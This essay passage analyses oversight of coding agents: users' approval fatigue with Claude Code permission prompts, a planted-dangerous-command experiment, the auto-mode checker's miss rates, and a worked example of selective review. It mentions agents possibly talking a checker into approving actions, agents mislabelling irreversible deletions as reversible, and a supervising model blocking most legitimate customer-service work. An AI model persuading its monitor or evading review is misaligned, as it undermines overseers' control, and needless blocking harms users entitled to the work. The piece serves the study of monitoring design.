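Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, treat both too much and too little reasoning as failures, and argue that agents should adjust the amount as the task develops. Under required checks, an agent would then write a paragraph of reasoning before deleting a database and perhaps nothing before reading a file.

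### The people who click "approve"

People who supervise agents can get tired and bored, so the hospital evidence applies more directly to them than to the agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

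A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands automatically, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the *plans* Claude Code showed them, so they were not approving everything automatically. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which isn't a reason to block a routine command.

An experiment with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

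| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding human approval to the checker would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, at least with people this inattentive.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is close to the missing experiment on checklist fatigue, because it measures how often people catch a planted error after different amounts of checking. The decline fits fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would have had with their own code. The exact figures warrant some caution too, because Anthropic sells the product and wanted to replace the requests.

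Many users were already avoiding permission requests, much as some hospital staff disable their alarms. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. Edits inside the project and actions that only read files go ahead without review. A separate model reviews the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

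| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

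The checker sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed them because an agent might talk the checker into approving something. In Anthropic's tests, the checker did worse when it also saw the explanations and the results of earlier commands. So an agent's reasoning before it acts may help the agent but still be bad to show to whoever approves the action.

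### Checking 400 actions or 12

Auto mode is selective, and an invented example shows when that helps. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, 12 of them irreversible. Over 100 days, it takes 40,000 actions, including 1,200 irreversible ones, of which 40 are dangerous mistakes. A reviewer paying full attention catches 80% of these mistakes and wrongly stops 1% of sound actions. The example ignores mistakes in reversible actions because someone can undo them.

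| What the reviewer checks | Reviews | True warnings | False warnings | Dangerous mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 a day, with full attention | 40,000 | 32 | 400 | 8 |
| All 400 a day, catching half as many mistakes | 40,000 | 16 | 400 | 24 |
| Only the 12 | 1,200 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Nine of the 12, with mistakes spread evenly | 900 | 24 | 9 | 16 |
| Nine of the 12, with half the mistakes in the other three | 900 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
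| 40 a day, including all 12 | 4,000 | 32 | 40 | 8 |

If attention never flagged, checking everything would miss no more than checking only the 12, but would take 33 times as many reviews and produce 400 false warnings instead of 12. The case for selective checking is therefore strongest when the reviewer is a person. Anthropic's automated checker blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted.

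Even a checker that doesn't tire can get in the way. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a second model judged every call that a customer-service agent made. It stopped 98% of prohibited tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of allowed ones because the second model blocked so much legitimate work. Putting the rules in the agent's own instructions stopped 94% of prohibited tasks and let the agent complete 64% of allowed ones.

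The selective check depends on sorting the actions correctly. In the fourth and fifth rows of the table, the system misclassifies three of the 12 irreversible actions as reversible, so nobody reviews them. If those three are no riskier than the other nine, the number of missed mistakes doubles from eight to 16. If they contain half of the dangerous mistakes, the number rises to 24, as many as a worn-out reviewer would miss when checking every action.

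The last case is quite likely if the agent sorts its own actions. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may try to delete it and, because of the same mistake, will label the deletion reversible. It would be safer to have a separate program sort actions by command and target, and send doubtful cases for review. In the last row, a cautious program sends the reviewer 40 actions a day, including all 12 irreversible ones. If that is few enough for the reviewer to stay alert, only eight mistakes are missed, with a tenth of the reviews needed to check everything.
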